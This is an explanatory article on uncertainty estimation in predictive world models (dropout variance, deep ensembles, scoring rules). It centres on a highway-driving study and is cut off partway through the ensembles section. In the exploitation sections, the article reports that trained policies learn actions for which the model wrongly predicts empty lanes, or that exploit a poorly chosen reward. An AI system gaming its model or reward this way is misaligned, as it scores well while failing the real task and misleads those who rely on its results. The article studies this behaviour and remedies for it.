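# How predictive models signal uncertainty about the future: dropout variance, ensembles and latent-variable sampling

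## What uncertainty in a forecast means

A predictive model is a learned function that takes the current state of a system, often together with an action, and predicts what comes next. Researchers also call it a forward model, a dynamics model or a world model. The system can be a robot arm, the frames of a video, the atmosphere or a stretch of highway. The model is usually a neural network and learns from recordings of the system's past behavior. Some of its forecasts will be wrong, and anyone who acts on them needs some indication of which ones. The usual method is to produce several forecasts for the same input and measure how much they differ, but what the difference means depends on its source.

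*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) describes a predictive model trained on 45 minutes of traffic-camera video of Interstate 80, a US highway. The video yielded 5,596 car trajectories and about two million transitions from one moment to the next. A car's state is a small overhead picture of the lanes and vehicles around it, plus its position and velocity. The action is two numbers, one for acceleration or braking and one for the change in steering. The model predicts the next state from the recent states and the action.

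One step is too short to plan a lane change. To predict further ahead, the model takes its own prediction and the next action as input, and repeats. A forecast made this way is called a rollout. Henaff and colleagues ran rollouts of up to 200 steps. After the first few steps, the model's predictions have replaced the camera images as input, so an early mistake carries into every later input.

### Why a single answer averages its futures

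Suppose a car ahead is about to swerve one metre to the left or one metre to the right, to −1 or +1, with equal chance, and nothing in the picture shows which. A model that can give only one answer, *a*, and that learns by minimising squared error, faces an expected error of

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1.

The expected squared error is smallest at a = 0, which puts the car in the middle, where it will never be. Predicting +1 would be exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is 2, because the squared error is 4 the other half of the time. In general, the best guess under squared error is the mean of the forecaster's beliefs, and the expected squared error that remains is their variance, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the example, that variance is 1. It is a good measure of how uncertain the forecast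 is, but a model that gives a single answer doesn't output it.

Switching to absolute error does not help much. Every guess from −1 to +1 then has the same expected error, 1, so training does not favor the two real outcomes over the values between them, which never occur. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) works through a similar two-outcome case and notes that, in practice, models trained on absolute error usually still end up near the mean.

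In pictures, averaging looks like blur. When Henaff and colleagues ran a single-answer version of their driving model, the predicted traffic grew blurrier the further ahead it went. Weather forecasters know the same effect as the "double penalty". A forecast that has the right storm in slightly the wrong place pays twice, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm that never came, while a forecast of a faint smear pays less. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put this in a formula. Scale the outcome to have a variance of 1, let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast and ρ its correlation with the outcome. The expected squared error is

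σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If a weather feature is only predictable to a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast shows it at half its natural strength, for an error of 0.75; at full strength the error is 1. GraphCast, a neural-network weather model trained on squared error, duly made the 2022 winter storm Eunice too weak three and a half days ahead. Subich and colleagues retrained it briefly with a loss that separates the strength of a feature from its placement, and its effective resolution went from 1,250 km to 160 km. So most of the blur came from the training objective and not from any limit of the network.

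A sharp forecast puts a storm in one place without showing how likely that place is. Sharpness can also increase squared error. A single sample from *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a weather model built to produce many different forecasts, looks much more like real weather than older learned forecasts do, but at long range it has a higher squared error than blurry forecasts.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) proved in *Expectations vs. Realities* that when the past does not fully determine the future, no single-answer forecaster can both minimise squared error and match the spread of real outcomes. This conflict gets worse the further ahead the forecast looks. In a simulated noisy system, the past left 5% of the variance undetermined at 20 steps, 57% at 100 and 87% at 200. At 200 steps, the forecasts with the lowest squared error therefore have only 13% of the variance of real outcomes.

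### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from what the input does not determine, so more training data does not remove it. If the pictures never contain a cue to which way the swerving car will go, extra highway video will not help the model predict it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, from limited data or imperfect training, and more data can reduce it. If the 45 minutes contain almost no emergency stops, the model will predict them badly, even if their course is quite regular, because it has had few examples to learn from.

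*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to spread the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty through deep learning. In its network for labelling street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high along object edges and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty was high on visually difficult patches, such as a footpath the network failed to recognise. Kendall and Gal also argued that very large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty.

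Models differ in how much more training can reduce their error. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five weather models trained under the same conditions. For the model that improved most, ten times as much training data cut the validation loss by a factor of up to 3.2. The paper measures training data by the number of samples processed, including repeats, so the improvement reflects both new data and longer training. Both count as reducing epistemic uncertainty under the definition above.

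Aleatoric uncertainty can come from detail missing from a model's input, even when the process being predicted is not fundamentally random. The atmosphere follows physical laws, but the grid of numbers that a weather model receives leaves out small-scale detail, so the effect of that detail is random as far as the model can tell. Similarly, some of the driving model's aleatoric uncertainty disappears if its input picture includes turn signals. For this reason, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention. Researchers dispute whether anyone can measure the two parts separately.

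It is worth trying to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different responses. If a car might go either way, a driver can leave it more room, but collecting more footage won't help. More footage does help when the uncertainty comes from missing data. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) tested the separation on small problems where a model chooses which new data to collect. In one, 750 training points sat in three clusters along a noisy curve. The epistemic part of the uncertainty, which comes from missing data, picked out the gaps between the clusters. Total uncertainty did not, because it was also high where the curve was noisy. After 150 rounds of collecting data, choosing by the epistemic part gave a better fit to new data than choosing by the total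 (an average log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better). The advantage was larger on a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57) and almost absent on a third task (−2.04 against −2.06), where the two quantities happened to rise and fall together.

In the control problem, epistemic uncertainty peaked in one corner because the dynamics there were harder to learn, although data were scarcest in a different corner. Scarce data and high epistemic uncertainty therefore coincide only roughly, even when the method works as intended.

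### Splitting the variance

Depeweg and colleagues separated the two parts with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Take several models that all fit the training data, each of which gives a range of possible outcomes for the same input. Then

total variance = variance across models of each model's mean + average over models of the variance within each model.

The variance between the models' average predictions represents epistemic uncertainty, and the variance within each model's predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose model A predicts that a car will be at 1 or 3 metres, with equal chance, and model B predicts 5 or 7, also with equal chance. The 4-metre gap between their averages reflects epistemic uncertainty, and the 2-metre gap between each model's two outcomes reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

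- A's mean is 2 and B's is 6. Both lie 2 away from the overall mean of 4, so the between-model part is 2² = 4.
- Within each model the two outcomes lie 1 away from that model's own mean, so each variance is 1, and the average is 1.
- Pooling the outcomes 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives squared distances from 4 of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average to 5. That is the total, 4 + 1.

Most of the uncertainty here is about which model to believe. If each model had instead predicted that the outcome would be either 1.76 or 6.24, the total would still be about 5, but all of it would come from within the models, and collecting data to decide between A and B would not reduce it.

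The identity is exact, but it uses only means and variances, a limit that *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose model A predicts that the swerving car stays at 0 for certain, and model B predicts that it goes to −1 or +1. The two contradict each other, yet both have a mean of 0, so the between-model part is zero. Depeweg and colleagues also give a version that replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. In this example the pooled forecast has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the models have 0.5 bits on average. The remaining 1 bit measures their disagreement, and it equals the information a single observation would give about which model was right. Variance remains the common choice for predicted positions and images, partly because it is much easier to compute.

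(Green and colleagues use the same law for another purpose. Their split runs across different pasts, not across different models, so neither of their terms measures epistemic uncertainty.)

### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in the training data. For the highway model, an example might be a car standing sideways across two lanes. The network still returns a picture and a velocity, with no sign that they are guesses. Henaff and colleagues illustrate the problem with several curves that fit the same few points but take arbitrary values outside the region those points cover.

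A controller that uses the model to choose actions makes this worse. It searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to choose ones whose predictions are arbitrary and happen to be too optimistic. If the controller then drove a real car, it would soon record what those actions really lead to, and the model would improve. A model trained only on a fixed set of recordings can't be corrected this way.

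Kendall and Gal argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs far from the training data. A network can learn how noisy outcomes are near its training examples, but farther away its noise estimate is as much an extrapolation as its forecast. Any warning would have to come from the between-model part of the variance. The law of total variance doesn't guarantee one, because that part only measures disagreement among the models one happens to have. If A and B both predict that the car will be at 4 metres, the between-model part is zero even if the car ends up at 10.

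### Checking the stated uncertainty against outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and how often, or how far, the forecasts are wrong. When a model gives a 30% chance that a car will change lanes, the car should change lanes about 30% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because a model that ignores the picture and always gives the average rate of lane changes is also calibrated. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) repeats forecasters' aim since the 2000s of making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which one can measure without knowing the outcomes, unlike calibration.

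Forecasters reward both at once by using scoring rules, which turn a probabilistic forecast and an outcome into one number. A poorly chosen rule can reward dishonest forecasts. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a training handout from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the example of an event with a true chance of 0.4. It first scores forecasts by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. An honest forecast of 0.4 scores 0.48 on average, while a forecast of 0 scores 0.40, so the forecaster does better by saying the event can't happen. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which fixes the problem because the honest forecast now averages 0.24 and the forecast of 0 still averages 0.40.

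A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for forecasting P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution attains the minimum. Such rules can therefore be used as training losses, where minimising them pushes a model towards the whole distribution of futures, just as minimising squared error pushes it towards the mean. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so knowing that a rule is proper is not enough to decide which one to use.

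Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. In Leutbecher's example, outcomes follow a bell curve centred on 0. Alice forecasts exactly that curve, and Bob forecasts one centred on 4. Over 10,000 trials, Alice's average penalty is 0.56 and Bob's is 3.53, but on the ten largest outcomes alone, Alice's is 2.70 and Bob's is 0.46. Testing a driving model only on recordings of crashes would similarly favour a model that predicts crashes too often.

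The penalty in that example is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, the usual proper scoring rule for a quantity such as temperature or position. For N sampled forecasts x₁ … x_N and an outcome y it is

CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second rewards spread among the samples, which stops the forecaster from bunching them all at one safe value. In the swerving car example, the samples are −1 and +1. If the car goes to +1, the distances to the outcome are 2 and 0, an average of 1. The double sum counts the gap of 2 twice, which gives 4, so the second term is 4/8 = 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it is the same if the car goes to −1. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. That error is 1 for a prediction of 0 and averages 1 for a prediction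 of +1, so both score worse than the pair of samples.

When the samples are random draws, the formula gives too high a score on average. Two draws from a perfect model of the swerve will sometimes both land on the wrong side, and over many pairs the formula averages 0.75, though the model's true score is 0.5. A "fair" version divides the double sum by 2N(N − 1) instead of 2N² and averages 0.5. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) used the fair version to train FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, with only two samples at a time. The paper also notes that the score checks each location separately, so a set of unconnected models, one per location, could score well and still produce impossible weather maps. In traffic, the equivalent would be predicting a sensible position for each of two cars but sometimes putting both in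 the same spot.

A simpler check is the spread-skill ratio, which is the spread of the samples divided by the error of their mean, both calculated as root mean squares over many cases. If the samples are distributed like the real outcomes, the spread and the error should match. Alet and colleagues read a ratio near 1 as good calibration, below 1 as overconfidence and above 1 as underconfidence. Suppose the outcome is always either −1 or +1. A model that puts half its samples at each value has a spread of 1 and its mean misses by 1, so the ratio is 1. A model whose samples centre on 0 with a spread of only 0.2 also misses by 1, so its ratio is 0.2.

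The overall ratio of spread to error can be exactly 1 even when the spread is larger in the cases with smaller errors. For example, the spread could be 2 and the error 1 in half the cases, and the spread 1 and the error 2 in the other half. Leutbecher's handout describes a better test, which groups cases by their predicted variance and compares spread with error inside each group. For deciding which forecasts to trust, ordering the cases correctly matters more than the overall ratio. All of these checks apply only to the cases tested, so good calibration on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of good calibration for a car standing sideways.

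### Where the variation comes from

Estimating uncertainty this way requires several forecasts for the same input, but an ordinary network gives only one. The three main methods produce more by varying different things. Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units in a single trained network. Each choice of units is a dropout mask, and the variance of the output across masks is the dropout variance. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and uncertainty is measured by how much their forecasts differ. Latent sampling uses one network and gives it a random input, the latent variable, which represents whatever the observed past leaves undetermined.

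Dropout masks and separate training change the model, so the spread of the resulting predictions is meant to capture the between-model part of the variance, while the spread across draws of a latent variable is meant to capture the within-model part. The methods can be combined. Henaff and colleagues used dropout masks together with a latent variable, and FGN consists of four separately trained networks, each with a random input of 32 numbers.

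Experiments have to establish whether the spread measures what its designers intend, and the answers to four questions differ by method. Does the spread grow where training data is scarce? Can the method separate randomness in the world from what the model has not learned, or does each signal reflect some of both? Is the signal still informative after a hundred steps of a rollout, when the model is running on its own predictions? How large must the spread be before a controller should reject the forecast?

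## Dropout variance as a measure of closeness to the training data

Dropout began as a training technique with no connection to uncertainty. A large network with few training examples can fit them almost perfectly in many different ways, most of which do worse on new cases. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, attributed this to hidden units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. They switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time the network processed a training example, so that no unit could depend on the others being present. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout, together with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130.

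Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A layer of N hidden units has 2^N dropout masks, and each mask gives a different network, though all share the same weights. At prediction time, they switched every unit back on and halved its outgoing weights, which gives nearly the average prediction in a single pass instead of one pass per network.

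Suppose a network's output is the sum of the contributions of two hidden units, 3 and 1. The four possible dropout masks give outputs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5. The network with halved weights gives the mean directly, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, but not the variance.

### Running one network many times

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using that spread as a measure of uncertainty. The network trains with dropout in the usual way. For a new input, one runs it T times with a fresh dropout mask each time and collects the outputs ŷ₁ … ŷ_T. For a single output number, the forecast and its variance are

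mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean².

The constant 1/τ represents noise in the outcomes and is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between two inputs comes from the rest of the second formula, the dropout variance. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their graphs but got reasonable estimates from 10. The passes can run in parallel. The method works on any network that already uses dropout, without retraining.

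The training loss gives one reason to expect low dropout variance near the training data. For a training example with outcome y, the squared error averaged over all masks splits into two parts:

average of (y − ŷ)² = (y − mean)² + dropout variance.

Training with dropout lowers the left-hand side at the training inputs, so it pushes down both the variance and the error of the mean there. In the two-unit example, contributions of 12 and −8 would also give an average output of 2, but the four masks would give 4, 12, −8 and 0, with a variance of 52. Dropout training discourages large contributions that cancel out in this way, but only on the training inputs. The variance can therefore be high on unfamiliar inputs, though it doesn't have to be, and researchers dispute how reliably this happens.

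### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani made the stronger claim that sampling dropout masks approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a distribution over possible functions, called the prior, and reweights the functions by how well each fits the data, which gives the posterior. The forecaster's epistemic uncertainty about an input is the spread of the posterior's predictions for it, which is large where functions that fit the data equally well disagree.

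A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that makes this calculation manageable. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the outputs for any two inputs vary together. With a common choice of covariance function, this relation weakens as the inputs get farther apart. An observation then constrains the function nearby but has little effect far away, so uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next, like the layers of a neural network, but its exact posterior is too hard to compute.

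In an appendix to the paper, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) derive the link to dropout in full. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a covariance function under which the outputs for two inputs go together if randomly weighted hidden units respond to both inputs alike. Approximating this with a finite number of units turns each layer of the process into a layer of a neural network. The unknown function is now a set of unknown weights.
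2. Replace the posterior over those weights with a simpler distribution, q. Under q, the outgoing weights of each hidden unit either take their learned values or are all zero, at random. Drawing a set of weights from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask.
3. Adjust the learned values to bring q as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This amounts to minimising a loss with one term for the fit to the data and one for the distance from the prior.
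4. Estimate the fit with one random mask per training example, and approximate the other term. The result is the usual loss for training with dropout, plus weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

On this argument, ordinary dropout training is already approximate Bayesian inference, and predicting with several masks recovers information that Gal and Ghahramani say "has been thrown away so far". The derivation holds for networks of any depth. But q is only the closest match to the posterior within a narrow family of distributions, and it can still be a poor one. Henaff and colleagues, who adopted the method for their driving model, acknowledge that approximations of this type can underestimate uncertainty by covering one region of the posterior and missing others. They judged that the more accurate method used by Depeweg and colleagues needed too much memory for predicting images.

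Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict values well past its end. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, the standard single-pass network predicted a plainly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. Running the same network with many dropout masks also gave a wrong value, but the predictions were spread widely around it.

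That result depended on the type of hidden unit. The spread widened away from the data with rectified linear units, whose response keeps growing with their input, but stayed bounded with hyperbolic tangent units, whose response levels off. This is because dropout variance depends on the size of the contributions that a mask can remove, as the two-unit example shows, and units that level off can make only limited contributions. A network's design therefore affects whether its dropout variance can indicate that an input is far from the data.

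Dropout's forecasts also had a better average log-likelihood than those of two specialised Bayesian methods on each of ten standard regression datasets. However, the test cases were random samples from the same datasets as the training cases, so the results show that dropout estimates uncertainty well on familiar inputs, not that it can detect unfamiliar ones.

Gal and Ghahramani also warn in the appendix that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated. Its scale varies with the data and the network, so a standard deviation of 5 means little by itself. If nearly all training inputs give values between 0.2 and 2, then 5 is very high, but if most give values between 10 and 15, it is unusually low. They recommend ranking each new value against the values for the training data.

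The dropout rate affects the scale too. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained models of a four-legged robot at three dropout rates and recorded the typical uncertainty two steps ahead, early in training. With the same data, it was 0.083 at a rate of 0.1, 0.179 at 0.4 and 0.385 at 0.8.

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, tested whether dropout variance can be used to detect an unfamiliar object on the road. They trained a network to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale car from camera images by imitating a conventional controller. The network predicted steering commands rather than future states, but it faced the same problem with new inputs. Its uncertainty estimate combined dropout variance with a learned estimate of noise. When an obstacle absent from the training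 images came into view, the uncertainty rose, and the system returned control to the conventional controller in time to avoid the obstacle.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that in this simulator the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". In a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart from images, larger unfamiliar objects raised the uncertainty more. The network was also so sensitive to the object's color that the team switched to greyscale images. The uncertainty therefore depended partly on how much the image had changed, regardless of how much the change mattered for control.

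### A policy that exploits its model's errors

Henaff and colleagues used dropout variance to keep a controller away from unfamiliar situations. They trained a policy, a network that takes the recent states and returns an action, entirely inside the predictive model, without letting it drive. Each training run is a rollout of several steps that starts from a recorded traffic scene, with the policy choosing the actions. A cost function scores the predicted states, and gradient descent adjusts the policy's weights to lower the total. The model's weights stay fixed.

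The cost has two parts. One measures how far other cars intrude into a safety zone around the controlled car, a zone that gets longer as the car speeds up. The other, with a fifth of the weight, measures overlap with the lane markings. Both depend only on the predicted images, so the policy can lower its cost either by driving well or by finding actions for which the model wrongly predicts an empty road.

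A policy can exploit errors even in a fairly accurate model. Suppose that ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and the model predicts nine correctly but gives the tenth a cost of 0.1. The policy will learn to choose the tenth action every time. Researchers call this model exploitation, and training the policy longer makes it worse.

### The uncertainty penalty

The remedy was to add a second cost, U, for states about which the model is uncertain. Over a rollout of T steps, the policy minimises

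Σᵢ [C(ŝᵢ) + λ U(ŝᵢ)],

where ŝᵢ is the predicted state at step i, C is the driving cost and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Henaff and colleagues used λ = 0.5. To calculate U, they ran the model with K different dropout masks, giving predictions f₁ … f_K, and took the trace of their covariance matrix:

U = tr Cov[f₁(s, a, z), …, f_K(s, a, z)] = Σⱼ Varₖ[fₖ(s, a, z)ⱼ].

Here s stands for the recent states, a for the action and z for the latent variable, and j indexes the numbers in the output. A covariance matrix has the variance of each output on its diagonal and, elsewhere, the degree to which each pair of outputs varies together. Using only the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, saves a lot of computation. Each prediction consists of 8,424 pixel values and four numbers for position and velocity, so the full matrix would have about 71 million entries. However, U ignores whether pixels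 change together, as they would if the predicted position of a whole car differed between dropout masks.

U is also differentiable with respect to the action. Once a mask is drawn, it is just a fixed set of zeros, so each masked network remains an ordinary differentiable function, and a variance is a simple formula in the networks' outputs. Writing f̄ⱼ for the average of output j over the masks, the gradient is

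∂U/∂a = (2/K) Σⱼ Σₖ (fₖⱼ − f̄ⱼ) ∂fₖⱼ/∂a.

The gradient of the dropout variance shows which change in steering or acceleration would bring the predictions from different dropout masks closer together, whereas a simple warning signal would only show that they differ. The gradient also passes back through the earlier steps of the rollout, so training can correct an action that looks harmless now but leads to an unfamiliar state two seconds later.

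The raw value of U needs a reference point, for the reason Gal and Ghahramani gave. Henaff and colleagues measured the mean and spread of U over the training data separately for each step of a rollout, because its normal level changes over the rollout. They subtracted the mean, divided by the spread and set any negative result to zero. A state whose uncertainty is at or below the training average therefore adds no penalty, so the policy has no incentive to seek out the most predictable traffic.

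All K masks receive the same latent variable z, so that U measures epistemic uncertainty, the between-model part of the variance. If the car ahead might swerve left or right, z can represent which of the two happens. With z fixed at "left", masked networks that have learned the situation well will all predict a swerve to the left, and U will be close to zero. If each mask received a fresh z instead, about half the networks would predict left and half right, and U would be large even though the model had nothing more to learn. The policy would then be penalized for any situation in which other drivers have a choice.

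U can overstate the between-model part of the variance. Suppose that one mask turns a given z into a swerve to the left and another turns the same z into a swerve to the right, but each mask produces both directions equally often across all z. The between-model part is then zero because the overall probabilities are the same under both masks, yet U is large because the predictions for this z differ. Averaged over z, U is never smaller than the between-model part, so any error in the average is an overestimate.

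### Keeping the model responsive to actions

The latent variable z created another problem. During training, a second network uses the true next state to choose z, so that z can encode information about that state that the past doesn't provide. But the next state also depends on the driver's actions, so z can encode their effects too. If z already encodes the effect of braking, the model can predict the next image accurately while making little use of the brake input. A policy trained in such a model learns little, because its actions barely change the model's predictions.

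Henaff and colleagues addressed this with a technique they call z-dropout. With some probability, training ignores the true next state and samples z from its prior, the distribution later used for forecasting. A z sampled this way contains no information about the action, so the model has to get that information from the action input. Z-dropout replaces the whole latent variable, only while the predictive model is training, and despite its name it does not measure uncertainty.

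The researchers tested this explanation by training policies with latent variables inferred from real recordings instead of random ones. If the latent variables carried the effects of the recorded driver's actions, they should outweigh the effects of the policy's actions. The success rate fell from 63.6% to 19.2% without z-dropout, and from 72.1% to 30.8% with it, so z-dropout reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

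### Results on the highway

In the test, a policy controlled one car on the recorded stretch of Interstate 80 while every other car followed its path from the data. Training used 80% of the recorded trajectories, validation 10% and testing 10%. A run counted as a success if the car reached the end of the segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Driver | Predictive model | Mean distance (m) | Success rate |
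|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | none | 209.4 | 100% |
| Constant speed and direction | none | 87.3 | 16.2% |
| Imitation of single actions | none | 73.8 | 7.3% |
| Policy without penalty | single-answer | 11.9 | 0.0% |
| Policy without penalty | latent-variable | 17.1 | 0.0% |
| Policy with penalty | single-answer | 162.4 | 69.1% |
| Policy with penalty | latent-variable | 166.8 | 71.8% |
| Policy with penalty | latent-variable with z-dropout | 171.2 | 74.8% |
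| Policy matching recorded trajectories | single-answer | 157.4 | 63.7% |
| Policy matching recorded trajectories | latent-variable | 70.0 | 4.6% |

Without the penalty, the policy never completed the segment and did much worse than a car that kept its speed and direction. Adding the penalty to the same single-answer model raised the success rate from 0% to 69.1%. The latent variable and z-dropout together added less than six percentage points. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from keeping the policy away from states where the model was uncertain.

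One unpenalised policy always failed in the test, travelling 14.9 metres on average, because it had found actions for which the model predicted clear lanes that did not exist. Its average predicted driving cost was 0.05, lower than the 0.13 for a penalised policy that succeeded 73.5% of the time. But dropout variance was extremely high for the false forecasts, and U was 1081.2 for the unpenalised policy, compared with 0.4 for the penalised one.

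The high value of U is stronger evidence than the low one. The unpenalised policy was not trained to raise or lower U, so 1081.2 is an independent sign that forecasts made with different dropout masks diverge when a policy exploits the model. The penalised policy was trained to make U small, so its value of 0.4 partly shows that the training worked. That policy could in principle have found states where the different masks give the same wrong forecast. The success rate in the test is evidence that it mostly did not.

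The policy that matched recorded trajectories points to another reading of the result. It learned to reproduce what human drivers did over many steps, without using dropout variance at all, and succeeded 63.7% of the time with the single-answer model. Much of the benefit may thus come from staying close to the recordings by any means. The advantage of U is that it doesn't require the recordings to show good driving. It only requires the policy to stay where the model has data, and the driving cost does the rest. (With the latent-variable model, the matching policy failed, probably because its training used inferred latent variables.)

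Replaying the other cars made the task unrealistic because they could not brake or move aside in response to the policy. If the policy slows down where the original driver did not, the car behind will run into it. In *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022), the 2019 policy crashed in 25.2% of replayed episodes, but in only 5.7% to 9.5% when learned policies drove the other cars. Most of the original failures may therefore have happened because the other cars could not react.

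Some crashes also reflect errors that the penalty did not fix. Sobal and colleagues replaced the model's learned prediction of the controlled car's own motion with exact equations and added a cost for leaving the road. The crash rate in replayed traffic fell to 15.1%. The off-road cost alone had no effect on that rate (25.4%), so the gain came from predicting the car's motion more accurately.

Success as a penalty also doesn't prove that dropout variance is calibrated. For the penalty to work, U has to be high in the very unfamiliar states that an unpenalised policy finds, and low in ordinary traffic. It doesn't have to distinguish a forecast that is off by one metre from one that is off by three. Normalising U and choosing λ also hide any error in its overall scale. The experiment measured how well the policies drove, and their success rate could be high even if U were useless for putting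 error bars on a single forecast.

### Later work

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021), by a separate group, tested the 2019 method on the same highway data. The 2019 method again had the best success rate of the learned methods, 70%, ahead of 60% for UMBRELLA's own planner. The main learned methods all earned a higher reward than the human drivers, even though they crashed more. The 2019 method scored 1.781 and the humans 1.463. The reward, taken from the 2019 study, favored staying in the middle of a lane and keeping clear of other cars more than human drivers do. A policy can exploit a poorly chosen reward just as it can exploit a poor model, and no measure of the model's uncertainty will prevent that.

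Computing time also limits the method. An uncertainty penalty on a policy adds computation only during training, because the finished policy needs one quick pass per action. A planner that searches for new actions at every time step has to run the model with every dropout mask during that search. Sobal and colleagues left the uncertainty penalty out of one such planner because it made each iteration impractically slow. Even without it, the planner took 1.16 seconds to choose an action for each 0.1 seconds of driving.

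Recent work still penalises uncertainty, but often measures it with ensembles instead of dropout. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends ensembles as a practical remedy for model uncertainty in planning. Zymla and colleagues compared the two signals as ways to decide how long a model's practice rollouts should be during training. Their system cut a rollout short once uncertainty passed a level fixed early in training, so that rollouts would grow longer as the model improved. This worked with an ensemble, but with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4 the rollouts mostly stayed at the four-step minimum because dropout variance did not fall far enough. They lengthened at a rate of 0.8, but accuracy improved only marginally. The researchers preferred the ensemble, partly because it has no dropout rate to tune.

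The same study reproduced the exploitation problem in 2026, using ensemble disagreement as the penalty. A policy without the penalty earned more reward inside the model and visited more uncertain states. As the penalty's weight increased, the gap between reward in the model and reward in a separate simulator shrank. The benefit Henaff and colleagues found therefore doesn't depend on dropout in particular.

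Penalising model uncertainty does not make planning safer in every task, however. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planner relied on distance readings from a laser scanner and could not observe everything around it. Increasing the penalty on ensemble disagreement raised its collision rate from 26% to 34%. The penalty steered the planner away from regions that were hard to predict, but in this task those tended to lie away from the obstacles, and a model can be confident in its predictions even when an obstacle is ahead. Replacing the penalty with one based on the shortest measured distance to an obstacle cut the collision rate to 1%.

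## Disagreement between separately trained networks

Dropout masks all share the weights from one training run, whereas each member of a deep ensemble is trained separately. If five separately trained networks give the same forecast, the data probably determine that forecast. If they disagree, the data fit more than one answer. Researchers had long averaged several networks to improve accuracy, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) turned the disagreement between them into a general method for estimating uncertainty. The method is attractive because it works with almost any network, needs no dropout layers and has very little to tune.

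### Training and combining the members

Each network has two outputs for every quantity it predicts: a mean μ(x), which is its best guess, and a variance σ²(x), which estimates how widely outcomes scatter around that guess. Squared error cannot train the second output because it doesn't depend on it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead treat the outcome y as a draw from a bell curve with the predicted mean and variance, and train the network to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. The loss is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood:

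loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

The network can shrink the second term by raising the variance where its errors are large, but this increases the first term. Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2. Ignoring the constant, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Over many similar inputs, training therefore moves the predicted variance towards the average squared error of the predicted mean. The log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule.

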